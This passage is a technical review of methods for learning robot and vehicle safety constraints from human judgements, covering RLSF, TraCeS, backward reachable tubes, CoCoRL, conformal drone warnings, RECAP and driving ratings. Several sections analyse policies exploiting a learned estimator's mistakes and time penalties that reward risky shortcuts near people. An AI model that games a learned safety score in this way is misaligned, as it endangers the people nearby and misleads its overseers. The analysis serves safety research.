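Low and colleagues call their credits "control-relevant safety surrogates" and do not claim to recover the hidden costs. A developer can use the credits to train a policy to satisfy the same judge. But a developer who later wants to allow one bump instead of two can't work out the stricter limit from the credits and needs new verdicts.

### When two things always go wrong together

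Steps that always occur together during training may occur separately later. Suppose a hospital delivery robot has made 100 runs. The judge accepted 80 runs on dry floors without incident, and rejected 20 in which the robot crossed a wet floor and narrowly missed somebody. Four explanations fit all 100 verdicts, but they predict different verdicts on two additional runs:

| What the judge objects to | Wet floor, nobody near | Dry floor, near collision |
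|---|---|---|
| Wet floors | Reject | Accept |
| Near collisions | Accept | Reject |
| Only the combination | Accept | Accept |
| Either one | Reject | Reject |

If the judge is consistent, these two runs are enough to identify the correct explanation. More runs like the original 100 would not help, because all four explanations perfectly predict the verdicts on such runs. High accuracy on held-out labels therefore can't rule out that the model has learned the wrong cause. A robot that has learned to avoid wet floors could score 100% and still pass very close to people on dry floors.

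The methods differ in how many accepted runs they need to correct such a mistake. RLSF scores a state by how often it occurs in accepted and rejected runs, so the wet floor would have to appear in about 20 accepted runs before its score reached one half. TraCeS could need fewer, because once an accepted run shows that the wet floor is harmless, the near collision can account for the rejections.

Low and colleagues say that a step gets a low credit if it occurs disproportionately in rejected runs. In the 100 runs, the wet floor meets this condition as well as the near collision does. A low credit is therefore evidence of an association with rejection, which may or may not be causal.

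Checkpoint labels can rule out some explanations for a rejection without extra runs. If the robot reaches the wet floor at step 100 and narrowly misses somebody at step 300, an acceptance at step 200 shows that the wet floor alone was not enough to make the judge reject the run. The label does not show whether the judge would also object to a near collision on a dry floor. Low and colleagues suggest that widely spaced checkpoints hurt performance on some tasks partly because they allow fewer of these before-and-after comparisons.

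The robot may never make the informative runs by itself, especially once it has learned to avoid wet floors. The selection rule in TraCeS may also miss them, because it relies on the spread of a single estimator's predictions, which can be small even when the estimator has learned the wrong explanation. Low and colleagues note that this spread is not the kind of uncertainty estimate an ensemble provides. A developer could train several estimators and label the runs on which their predictions differ, but this works only if the estimators have learned different explanations. Staging the missing runs is more reliable. For the near collision on a dry floor, a foam figure could stand in for the person.

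### Failures and unavoidable failures

A learned constraint can also identify the right hazard but place it too early. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue that inverse constraint learning, which infers constraints from safe demonstrations, recovers the backward reachable tube (the states from which failure is unavoidable) rather than the failure set.

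In the cart example, an expert who never hits the wall also never drives at 2 m/s within 2 m of it, because a collision would follow. Forbidding the wall therefore leads to the same best behaviour as forbidding the whole tube, and the demonstrations can't show which rule the expert had in mind.

Qadri and colleagues then prove that an idealised learning algorithm arrives at the tube. It trains a policy for reward alone, with enough randomness to reach every state, and fits a classifier that separates this policy's states from the expert's. If $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the frequencies with which the learner and the expert visit state $s$, the best classifier gives the score

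$$\hat{c}(s) = \ln \frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

The score is infinite in every state the expert never visits. If the expert sometimes visits each state outside the tube, the states with infinite scores are exactly those inside it.

Real experts have habits, so they leave many safe states unvisited, and the classifier can't tell those from dangerous ones. Demonstrations of many different tasks reduce this problem. The definition of the tube also assumes the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind at the wrong moment. An expert who drives in calm weather could pass through part of this tube unharmed, so the proof requires experts who guard against the worst case.

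To test the result, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars with the same forward drift. The agile car could reverse at a speed of 0.9, while the other could manage only 0.1 and turned more slowly. Disturbances could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. They trained expert policies to drive around a circular obstacle, collected about 200 demonstrations for each car and learned a constraint from them. They also computed the true tubes numerically.

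Both learned constraints resembled the corresponding tubes. The tube nearly matched the obstacle for the agile car and was larger for the less agile one. Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier work often used agile robots, which could give the impression that the method always recovers the failure set. They attribute the remaining errors to the limited coverage of the demonstrations.

The spacing of the labels also helps determine whether the model encodes the failure set or the tube. Suppose the judge rejects any run with a collision, and the episode is long enough for an unavoidable collision to happen. Then every state in the tube occurs only in rejected runs. RLSF's formula gives such states a score of 0 and a cost of 1, so with whole-episode labels RLSF learns the tube, together with any harmless states it misclassifies. With single-step labels, it learns the failure set. In TraCeS,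 checkpoint labels tie the drop in probability to the collision, but a single label at the end allows the drop at any point from the moment the collision becomes unavoidable.

### Moving a constraint to another robot

Learning the tube helps on the robot that produced the data, because the policy gets a warning before the collision and has fewer options to search. On a robot with different brakes, the warning comes too far from the obstacle or too close to it.

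Suppose a light cart can brake four times as hard as the cart in the first example, so it needs only 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. A constraint learned on the heavy cart would keep the light cart 2 m from the wall at that speed. This is safe, but the extra 1.5 m is unnecessary and could make a narrow room impassable.

At 2 m/s, a constraint learned on the light cart keeps the heavy cart out of only the last 0.5 m before the wall. If the heavy cart trains with this constraint, it can learn to brake early enough to stay out of the forbidden zone. But if the constraint only triggers an emergency stop, the heavy cart hits the wall, because it needed to start braking 1.5 m earlier.

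Qadri and colleagues argue that training a less agile robot on a moderately agile robot's tube also makes it too cautious, because it has to avoid the tube of a tube. That can happen, but not in this braking example. A heavy cart that stops just short of the wall stays outside the light cart's tube the whole time it brakes, so it needs no extra margin.

Qadri and colleagues suggest two remedies, which they leave for future work. Researchers could learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics, or learn one constraint for each of several robots and keep only the states that all the constraints forbid. For the two carts, the second remedy would leave the light cart's tube, which is closer to the failure set than the other cart's tube but still larger than the failure set.

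Chirra and colleagues had already tried something close to the first remedy. They learned a cost with RLSF on Point, a simple simulated robot that can turn and move forwards or backwards, and froze it. They then used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, from scratch on the same task without new labels. For comparison, they trained Doggo with the true cost. The results are averages over three training runs:

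| Task | Measure | True cost | Transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Reward | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | Steps with a violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal | Reward | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal | Cost (limit 40) | 40.9 | 37.3 |

Doggo was slightly safer with the transferred cost than with the true cost, and earned 74% and 83% as much reward. Chirra and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is reasonable given so few runs.

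The conditions favoured transferring the cost model to Doggo. Chirra and colleagues left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the model and kept only the sensor readings for goals, boundaries and obstacles. The model therefore could not directly represent a braking distance that grows with speed. In the Goal task, single-step labels marked the failures themselves, and contact with an obstacle counts as a failure for either robot. Doggo also trained with the frozen cost model, so it could learn its own safe distances.

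Doggo made little progress on either task even with the true cost. Its reward on Goal was 1.45, while Point's best run with the true cost earned 26.2. The test therefore provides little evidence about a fast robot whose stopping distance matters. A cost that leaves out speed also can't represent a speed limit or the pothole example, where the verdict depends on how fast the car swerves.

### A guarantee from demonstrations

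Demonstrations can support a stronger guarantee than the methods above provide, if the designer accepts stronger assumptions. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that doesn't require knowledge of what each demonstrator was trying to achieve. It describes each demonstrated policy by its average total for each known feature, with later steps counting for less.

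Suppose the features are time outside the lane and time spent speeding. One safe driver averages (4, 0) and another (0, 4). If the unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features, a policy that averages (2, 2) has a cost halfway between theirs. It can't exceed the limit if neither driver does. More generally, CoCoRL allows any policy whose features are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

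$$f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i f(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1$$

Lindner and colleagues prove that all these policies are safe and that they form the largest set that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The set excludes a policy that averages (4, 4), as it should, but it also excludes one that averages (0, 0), because CoCoRL does not include the assumption that less speeding is safer. If the demonstrators are close to optimal and have varied enough goals, the set eventually contains the best safe policy for new goals of the same kind.

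The proof requires safe demonstrators, costs that are linear in the chosen features, and the same dynamics as in the demonstrations. It also assumes that the average features are known exactly. If the learner estimates them from recorded runs, the average cost can exceed its limit by a small amount, and halving that amount takes four times as many runs. The guarantee covers average costs, so individual runs may still be unacceptable. In a driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues found that the learned constraints transferred safely to other tasks and environments, but the theorem does not cover changes in dynamics.

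They also show why fitting a reward to the demonstrations can't replace the constraint. Suppose a shortcut has a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.5. The best safe policy takes the shortcut half the time. A reward function that makes this policy optimal must give both routes the same value, so always taking the shortcut is also optimal, even though its average cost is twice the limit.

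Accept-or-reject labels could add information that safe demonstrations lack. Suppose a consistent judge applies a linear limit to each run's features, accepts a run at (0, 0) and rejects one at (3, 3). A run at (5, 5) must then also be unacceptable, because otherwise (3, 3), which lies between the two, would have to be acceptable. Each verdict can therefore extend the region known to be safe or the region known to be unsafe, and the learner needs more verdicts in the gap between them.

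### Rules that people can read

A safety inspector would probably prefer a list of rules to a neural network. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to infer interpretable driving rules from drone recordings of traffic on motorways and at intersections and roundabouts. The system scores each transition between consecutive states, giving lower scores to more human-like driving. A planner then searches for trajectories whose scores stay below 0.05.

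A neural network with 23 inputs and three hidden layers computes the score, so nobody can read a traffic rule directly from it. The researchers themselves wrote the planner's readable limits, such as a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² and a minimum gap of 10 m to the car in front.

Geng and colleagues report that 0.00% of steps violated the learned constraint on roundabout and motorway recordings that the system had not seen in training, but they measured this with the same learned score that had guided the planner. On those recordings, the violation rates for the separate collision constraint were 4.70% and 4.58%. These violations were not necessarily crashes, since the constraint as written concerns the 10 m gap, but they show that a trajectory can satisfy the learned score and still break a rule that matters for safety.

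The learned score also barely separated the four methods compared, which all violated it in at most 0.08% of steps on the intersection recordings. The training formula in the paper may explain this, because it treats a normalising factor as constant although that factor depends on the network's weights. Taken literally, the formula gives the best fit when every transition scores 0, so the network would never flag a violation. The program may train the network differently, but a low violation rate on this score is weak evidence of safe driving.

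Rules are easier to inspect if the learner expresses them in a readable language. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. A genetic algorithm proposes formulas that might explain a set of demonstrations, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy that obeys each proposal. The learned constraints transferred to a real robot that inserts a peg into a shallow hole. A readable formula might still describe a habit of the demonstrators instead of a safety requirement.

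People can also write the rules themselves. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, cites work that translates motorway and intersection rules into temporal logic. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) encodes parts of the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority. A vision-language model converts the camera image into true-or-false statements about the scene, from which a logic program derives the context needed to check compliance. The rules are readable because people wrote them, but errors in the vision-language model can still cause a wrong verdict. This approach also can't cover requirements that nobody has managed to write down.

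### Breaches that the robot can undo

TraCeS assumes that later good behaviour can't cancel a violation. To test this assumption, suppose a robot arm reaches into a person's space at step 30 of a 100-step run and withdraws at step 50, with a checkpoint every 20 steps.

If any entry is a violation, the judge accepts the prefix up to step 20 and rejects all later prefixes. If the judge tolerates visits of up to 30 steps, a violation can occur only at the 31st step of a visit, so all five labels are acceptances. Both rules satisfy the assumption. The second also shows that the assumption allows recoverable breaches, as long as there is a deadline for withdrawing. An estimator with memory can learn to count the steps.

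The assumption fails if the judge labels each prefix by where the arm is at that moment. The labels are then accept, reject, accept, accept, accept. The estimator's probability can't rise after step 40, so it can't fit both the rejection and the acceptances that follow. With many such runs in the training data, the best fit is a probability of 1 at step 20 and 0.75 from step 40 onwards. The run then has a surrogate cost of $-\ln 0.75 \approx 0.29$, nearly three times the limit of 0.105 for an acceptability rate of 90%, even though the judge accepts the complete run.

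This contradiction can't arise when each run has only one label, given at the end. If its input identifies the last step, the estimator can represent any rule about complete runs by keeping the probability at 1 until that step. But the robot then gets the penalty long after the arm entered the person's space, and policy training has to link the penalty to that earlier movement.

The assumption also affects what the robot learns to do after a violation. Once the arm has entered the person's space and the judge has rejected the run, a well-fitted estimator gives the remaining steps credits near 1, so staying there adds almost no surrogate cost. RLSF doesn't have this problem if it correctly classifies the states inside the person's space as unsafe, because every step there adds to the total. With TraCeS, the developer has to reward withdrawal separately or program a fixed retreat.

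## Whole-episode judgements on physical robots and road vehicles

Most of the training described so far took place in simulators, where a rejected run causes no physical damage. Nobody seems to have published a study in which a physical robot learns a safety constraint from human accept-or-reject labels on whole episodes, although a small study could easily go unnoticed. The closest work uses labels on simulated flights, on task success or on a few seconds of driving.

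Training on physical hardware is slow and can do harm. Some of Low and colleagues' simulated policies trained on about 20,000 episodes. At 200 seconds per episode, one robot would need 46 days without a break, and every safety violation would happen in the real world. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, describes both problems. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), which learns a constraint from a person's directional corrections, adds that unsafe examples are hard to collect because a robot usually operates within its safe region.

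### A drone that learned from simulated flights

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) collected the dangerous examples in a simulator built from images of the room where they later flew a real quadcopter. One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 that looked unsafe, for example because the drone passed too close above a table or went through a ladder.

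Unlike a verdict at the end, stopping a flight also marks the moment of failure. The drone's state at that moment, called an error state, consists of nine numbers for its position, orientation and velocity. In the simplest version of the method, a new state counts as suspect if it lies within a distance $r$ of any recorded error state. To choose $r$, the program measures the distance from each of the $N$ error states to its nearest neighbour among the others, sorts these distances and takes the $k$-th smallest, where

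$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

and $\epsilon$ is the share of future error states that the region may miss. With 52 error states and the researchers' choice of $\epsilon = 0.096$, $k$ is 48. Conformal prediction, the statistical theory behind this rule, then guarantees that the region contains at least 48/53, or 90.6%, of new error states on average. The flight tests used a refined version that also takes the distance to the nearest safe state into account, with the same guarantee.

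The guarantee holds for any distribution of error states, as long as new flights use the same policy under the same conditions. But with $N$ error states, the smallest miss rate it can support is $1/(N+1)$, which is 1.9% for 52 error states, so a lower rate requires more failures.

Changing the policy to avoid the suspect region also changes where its errors occur. In a simulated test with unknown obstacles and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the original policy collided in 52% of flights. Forbidding the region reduced the collision rate only to 32%, because the drone now hit the corners of obstacles, where it had recorded no errors. RLSF and TraCeS can correct such mistakes by collecting new labels as the policy changes, but Feldman and colleagues wanted to improve the policy in one go.

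The original policy therefore stayed in charge until its planned path entered the region, when a backup controller steered towards an earlier safe flight. This reduced collisions from 52% to 14% in the same test. If the backup always worked, the rate would be about 5%, which is 52% multiplied by the 10% miss rate. The average over repeated data collections was close to that estimate.

The real drone made 30 flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. It flew higher above the table than the original policy did in simulation, and it no longer went through the ladder. The learned danger score occasionally crossed its threshold, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to differences between the simulator and the real drone. They don't report how many of the 30 flights the labeller would have accepted.

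### How success labels train a robot arm

People already label complete runs of physical robots, but usually for success. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence used such labels to improve a two-armed robot that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes. Raters assess each episode on several quality measures, which the team combines into one label, success or failure. Their method, RECAP, converts the label into a reward for every step:

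$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. In a successful run, the rewards from any step onwards sum to the negative of the number of steps left. A neural network called the value function learns to predict this total from camera images and the instruction. A single label therefore provides a training target for every step of the episode.

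The program then scores each action by comparing the prediction $V(o_t)$, based on the observation $o_t$, with the prediction 50 steps later:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 1,000 steps:

| What happens in the next 50 steps | Predicted steps left afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at the expected pace | 950 | 0 |
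| An unusually quick grasp | 900 | +50 |
| The robot drops the object | 1,400 | −450 |

As in RUDDER, changes in a prediction show which steps mattered, but RECAP predicts only the part of the return still to come.

RECAP trains the policy to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, instead of using PPO. An extra text input shows whether each action is "positive", meaning that its advantage is above a threshold. The team usually sets this threshold so that about 40% of the new data count as positive. During operation, the input is always "positive", so the robot imitates the better actions. When an expert takes over to correct a mistake, RECAP marks the expert's actions as positive whatever their predicted advantage.

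The table shows how many episodes the team collected for each task and what improved. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour. The improvements are relative to the policy that collected the first of these episodes.

| Task | Episodes without corrections | Episodes with corrections | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | Throughput up 50% |
| Diverse laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
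| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Box assembly | 1,200 | 720 | Throughput doubled |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except diverse laundry, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Each task used a few hundred to two thousand episodes, far fewer than the simulated safety experiments. However, the model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then on further demonstrations of the specific task.

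It is harder to tell how much the labels contributed. Only the T-shirt task used no human corrections, and the policy's success rate on that task already had little room to improve. Most of the gain was in speed, which the reward encourages through the penalty of 1 per step rather than through the label.

In a more revealing test, the shirt was laid out so that the robot often folded it wrongly, and a run counted as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing upwards. After two rounds of 600 episodes, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this required no corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 episodes without corrections and 658 with them, so it is unclear whether labels alone removed the mistake.

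### Why success is not safety

A success label covers only the accidents that the definition of success rules out. In the espresso task, dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee counts as a failure, but swinging the portafilter past someone's face does not if the coffee arrives on time.

The time penalty can favour dangerous movements. Suppose the robot is predicted to take a detour around a person, but instead passes within a few centimetres of them and saves 50 steps. If nothing goes wrong, the shortcut has an advantage of +50, and the policy is trained to imitate it. Amin and colleagues report success and throughput but no separate measure of safety, so their results don't show whether the faster robots also took more risks.

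Raters could mark dangerous runs as failures, but combining safety and task success in one label would let the robot trade safety for speed. If the failure penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ were 1,000, a shortcut that saves 50 steps would score better whenever raters rejected it less than 5% of the time. The threshold for good actions is also relative, so about 40% of the data would count as positive even if every recorded run passed too close to someone. With a constraint on the acceptability rate, training would instead keep raising the penalty until the judge rejected few enough runs.

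Researchers have begun to score the two separately in vision-language-action models. According to *VLSA* (2025), SafeVLA builds safety constraints into reinforcement learning. *VLSA* argues that such training usually treats safety as a soft goal, with nothing to enforce it while the robot is running, and adds a safety layer to enforce it.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate, from camera images, the region where the robot can still stay safe (the complement of the backward reachable tube). The policy pursues the task inside this region and focuses on recovery near its edge. On five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, cumulative safety cost was 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA, and the success rate was 0.13 higher. These costs don't measure what share of runs a person would accept. The training scores come from a vision-language model that follows a written rubric,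 so a hazard missing from the rubric could go unpenalised.

In *SafeDojo* (2026), a model predicts the video that would follow from an action. The program uses these predictions to estimate task progress and collision risk separately, and the policy can practise on predicted runs instead of risking real collisions. This protects people only to the extent that predicted collisions match real ones.

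Even separate scores for success and safety can hide how often a robot achieves both in the same run. If it succeeds in 90% of runs and a judge accepts 85% as safe, the share of runs that are both successful and safe could be anywhere from 75% to 85%. A developer who labels each run for both success and safety can report that share directly.

### Human ratings of driving paths

For road vehicles, the most relevant public labels are ratings of short paths. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 4,021 driving segments from Waymo, the self-driving car company. Each segment lasts 20 seconds and shows a rare situation, such as a flock of birds in the road. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, about 0.03% of the driving was unusual enough to qualify.

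Experts rate three possible paths for the five seconds after a chosen moment in a segment, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). At least one path always scores above 6. Waymo has released the ratings for 479 validation segments. It keeps the ratings for the test segments hidden and uses them to score other people's planners.

Xu and colleagues use human raters for reasons similar to those in the pothole example. Existing automatic scores heavily penalise a car for leaving the road, even when this avoids an accident. These scores also require the positions and movements of other road users, which are hard to annotate for a flock of birds.

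A new planner's path rarely matches any of the three rated ones exactly, so Waymo's rater feedback score uses the rating of the nearest. *NTR* (2026) explains the calculation. Three and five seconds ahead, the program measures how far the planner's path is from each rated path:

$$d = \max\left(\frac{|\Delta_{\text{lat}}|}{r_{\text{lat}}},\; \frac{|\Delta_{\text{lng}}|}{r_{\text{lng}}}\right)$$

$\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ are the sideways and lengthwise differences, and $r_{\text{lat}}$ and $r_{\text{lng}}$ are tolerances that grow with speed. Suppose the tolerances are 1 m and 4 m, a path is rated 9, and the planner's path ends up 0.5 m to the side of it and 3 m behind. Then $d$ is 0.75, which is within tolerance, so the planner's score is 9. Outside the tolerance, the score falls with distance, but not below 4.

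This minimum makes the score a poor test of safety. A path that resembles none of the rated ones and hits a pedestrian still earns at least 4. A planner that scored 8.5 in 95% of scenes and hit a pedestrian in the other 5%, scoring 4 each time, would average about 8.3. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists lower hidden-test scores for the planners SimWAM (7.84) and FROST-Drive (7.856), and *NoRD* (2026) also gives a lower score, 7.986, for the planner Poutine.

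Researchers can also train on the ratings. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* leaves a large driving model unchanged and trains only a small controller, which adjusts how strongly the model's reasoning influences its path. It uses 120 rated scenes for training and another 358 for comparison. With so few examples, training only a small controller is a sensible precaution against memorising them. But training for a high rater feedback score does little to discourage the worst paths, because of the same minimum.

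Rating a proposed path is safer than judging a completed run, because experts can reject a dangerous manoeuvre without anybody driving it. However, they see only five seconds. Other road users can't react to a path the car never took, and small risks can add up over a trip. A 30-minute drive contains 360 five-second intervals. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of containing something unacceptable, a judge of the whole trip would reject about 30% of trips.

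### Detectors that raise an alarm during a run

Labels on completed runs can also train a detector that raises an alarm during a later run. *SAFE* (2025) introduces one for vision-language-action models. Each training run is labelled only as a success or a failure, with no record of when the failure began. The detector uses the numbers the model computes internally just before choosing an action. The researchers found that these numbers are similar across tasks when the model is failing.

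In the simpler of two versions, a small network $g$ scores the internal numbers $e_i$ at each step, and the failure score at step $t$ is a running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_i)\big)$$

Training raises this total at every step of a failed run and lowers it at every step of a successful one. Each step therefore takes its run's label, as in RLSF, so a harmless step can count as a sign of failure if it occurs mostly in failed runs. The team reduced this risk on the physical robot by collecting 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, a total of 780 labelled runs.

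On simulated tasks left out of its training, the detector scored a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best alternative method reached 74%. On tasks included in training, the two versions of *SAFE* reached 81% and 82%, hardly better than the best alternative at 81%. On the physical robot arm, the simpler version again did best.

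The number of failures the detector catches depends on the alarm threshold. *SAFE* sets this threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs of the same kind trigger a false alarm. The calibration runs come from familiar tasks, so this limit may not hold on new tasks. The method also does not limit the share of failures that the detector misses.

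By contrast, Feldman and colleagues' warning system for the drone limits misses but not false alarms. They also tested it on a drone that steers by camera, after an annotator had watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed unlikely to pass through a gate. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit for every way of encoding the images, but the false-alarm rate depended on the encoding. A limit on misses is more useful for safety than a limit on false alarms, though a system could meet it by raising an alarm on every flight.

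An alarm also has to come early enough. *SAFE* plots accuracy against the average time of the alarm as the threshold varies. The curves suggest that it can sometimes detect a failure before a person would have stepped in. In two examples on the physical robot, however, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip. That is soon enough to try again but too late to protect someone from a falling object. Feldman and colleagues' guarantee doesn't ensure any warning time either, because an alarm at the moment the labeller would have stopped the flight counts as a success. Labellers can build in a margin by stopping flights early.

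False alarms become a bigger problem as the robot improves. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, as in *SAFE*'s data from the physical robot, about one alarm in nine is false. If only 1% fail, 1,000 runs produce 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

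## Risks that remain when the robot is deployed

A robot that meets its training target can still do harm, because the target allows some failures. With an acceptability rate of 0.9, a fleet that runs 1,000 episodes a day may have 100 rejected. At 0.99, the strictest setting that Low and colleagues tried, it may have ten rejected. The cautious cost limit in TraCeS could keep the real number lower, but they did not measure it.

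### What the acceptability rate leaves out

The rate is per episode, so its meaning depends on how long an episode lasts. A robot arm running 30-second episodes back to back completes 960 in an eight-hour shift. If the judge would reject one episode in a thousand, there is a 62% chance that the shift includes at least one the judge would reject.

The rate is also an average over everyone the robot meets. Suppose 1% of a delivery robot's episodes involve a wheelchair user, and the robot blocks the ramp in all of them. The judge still accepts 99% of the robot's episodes. A developer can guard against this by setting a separate rate for each group or situation and labelling enough episodes from each.

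Severity is harder to deal with, because a scratch and an injury count equally in a verdict. If two policies are rejected equally often, training selects the one that earns more reward, even if it is the only one that injures people.

A binary label can leave out large differences in how severe violations are. In a physical experiment in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles with and without a safety filter, a program that can override the robot's actions. Any spilled sweet counted as a violation. The arm spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Without the filter, it often spilled about 85% of the bag. With it, three of the four spills were a single sweet and the worst was 24% of the bag, a reduction in severity that the violation counts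 don't show.

Low and colleagues leave grading the severity of harm to future work. One option is to ask the judge two questions about each run, whether anything was damaged and whether anybody was hurt, and to allow a much lower rate of injuries than of damage. Each question would need its own estimator and Lagrange multiplier. But if injuries are very rare, the injury estimator will have few or no rejections to learn from. Rare, severe harms therefore need protection that doesn't depend on past examples, such as a hard limit on the arm's force.

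### Violations while the robot learns

Low and colleagues acknowledge that TraCeS, like other Lagrangian methods, allows violations during training. Even a policy that met a 90% target from the first episode would have about 2,000 rejected episodes in a training run of 20,000.

One suggestion is to train the policy in simulation before deployment, so that safety violations during training do no physical damage. The policy's safety after deployment then depends on how closely the simulator matches the real robot. During this training, the human judges never see failures that the simulator can't produce, such as a snagged cable.

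They also suggest labelling failures that come to light in use, and refining the estimator and policy with those labels. This can prevent a second accident of the same kind, but not the first. It can also distort the training data, because people report failures more often than ordinary runs. Suppose a harmless doorway appears in 10,000 acceptable runs and 100 unacceptable ones. With every run labelled, RLSF would score the doorway at 0.99. If the developer labels all 100 failures but only 50 of the acceptable runs, the score falls to 0.33 and RLSF treats the doorway as unsafe. The opposite error, treating something unsafe as safe, is more dangerous, and it can arise if the developer counts every run without a complaint as acceptable, because unreported failures are then labelled as safe.

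Another way to reduce harm is to replace the hazard with a safe substitute. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 lifts that spilled sweets so that their model could learn what a spill looks like. To test the filter, they used a policy that had not learned to avoid spills, trained on demonstrations with the bag sealed on the inside so that nothing fell out. This works for spills, but there is no safe substitute for how a frightened child moves.

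### When the policy finds the estimator's mistakes

An estimator can be accurate on most behaviour and still be wrong about the behaviour that the policy chooses. Suppose a robot can cross a room in 1,000 ways, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 are not, and the unacceptable ones are all faster. An estimator that is right about 95% of each group accepts 855 of the acceptable ways and 5 of the unacceptable ones. Only 0.6% of the ways it accepts are unacceptable, but a policy trained to be fast will choose one of them because they are the fastest.

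Optimisation leads the policy towards dangerous shortcuts that the estimator wrongly accepts as safe, because they earn more reward. If the estimator wrongly rejects a safe route, the policy merely takes another.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a failure in a related method. They trained a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow from an action, on images of a simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering one of the two forbidden regions. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, it predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe. A program that searches these predictions for a safe action can then choose to drive straight into the hazard.

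New labels correct such mistakes if the judge sees them. In the room example, the policy takes one wrongly accepted route, the judge rejects it, and the estimator learns to reject it too. After five rounds, the policy has no mistakes left to exploit, as long as fixing one doesn't create another. That condition isn't guaranteed with neural networks, because a change that corrects one prediction also shifts others.

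Low and colleagues' results suggest that repeated labelling can limit the problem on simple tasks. TraCeS optimised its policies against an imperfect estimator for millions of steps, yet their average true cost stayed below 25 on all twelve tasks. Low and colleagues don't report a run with the estimator frozen after pretraining, so it's unclear how much the fresh labels contributed.

Human labels can't correct a mistake if the program never selects a run that contains it or if the recording doesn't show it. Labelling might also stop too early. If policy training continues after the last labels come in, the policy can learn a new mistake that nobody has checked.

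The remedy for an early stop is to freeze the policy, run it and have people judge a random sample of the runs. If the policy exploits a mistake in 1% of its runs, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those runs. The estimator can't replace the judges, since the policy was trained to satisfy it. If the sample reveals a problem and training resumes, people need to judge a fresh sample of runs from the new policy.

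### New places, people and hardware

Labels cover only the situations in which people collected them. Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter outside those situations. Its training data showed only a red Skittles bag on a wooden table. They replayed a recorded lift known to cause a spill, but changed the bag or the background.

The filter still prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth over the table. It failed with both classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and feel more like paper than Skittles bags, and whose sweets differ in weight. With the classic bag, the filter began to intervene before the sweets fell out, but too late to prevent the spill.

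Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image-processing network recognised the new bags as similar objects, while the part that predicts motion had learned only how a Skittles bag behaves. If so, a change in physics can be more dangerous than a change in appearance, because the scene still looks familiar. Worn brakes or a heavier load could cause the same problem.

Missing data can make a model either too cautious or too confident. In another test, Nakamura and colleagues trained a model on data from a simulated car that only drove straight or turned left. The filter then treated failure as unavoidable wherever the car needed to turn right to escape. That error restricts the car without endangering anybody, whereas the model in Seo and colleagues' example wrongly predicted that a forbidden region was harmless.

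TraCeS has an additional risk because its policy also relies on the estimator's summary of the run so far. In unfamiliar conditions, the summary could be wrong, and a robot that has used up its allowance of unsafe steps might act as if it had plenty left.

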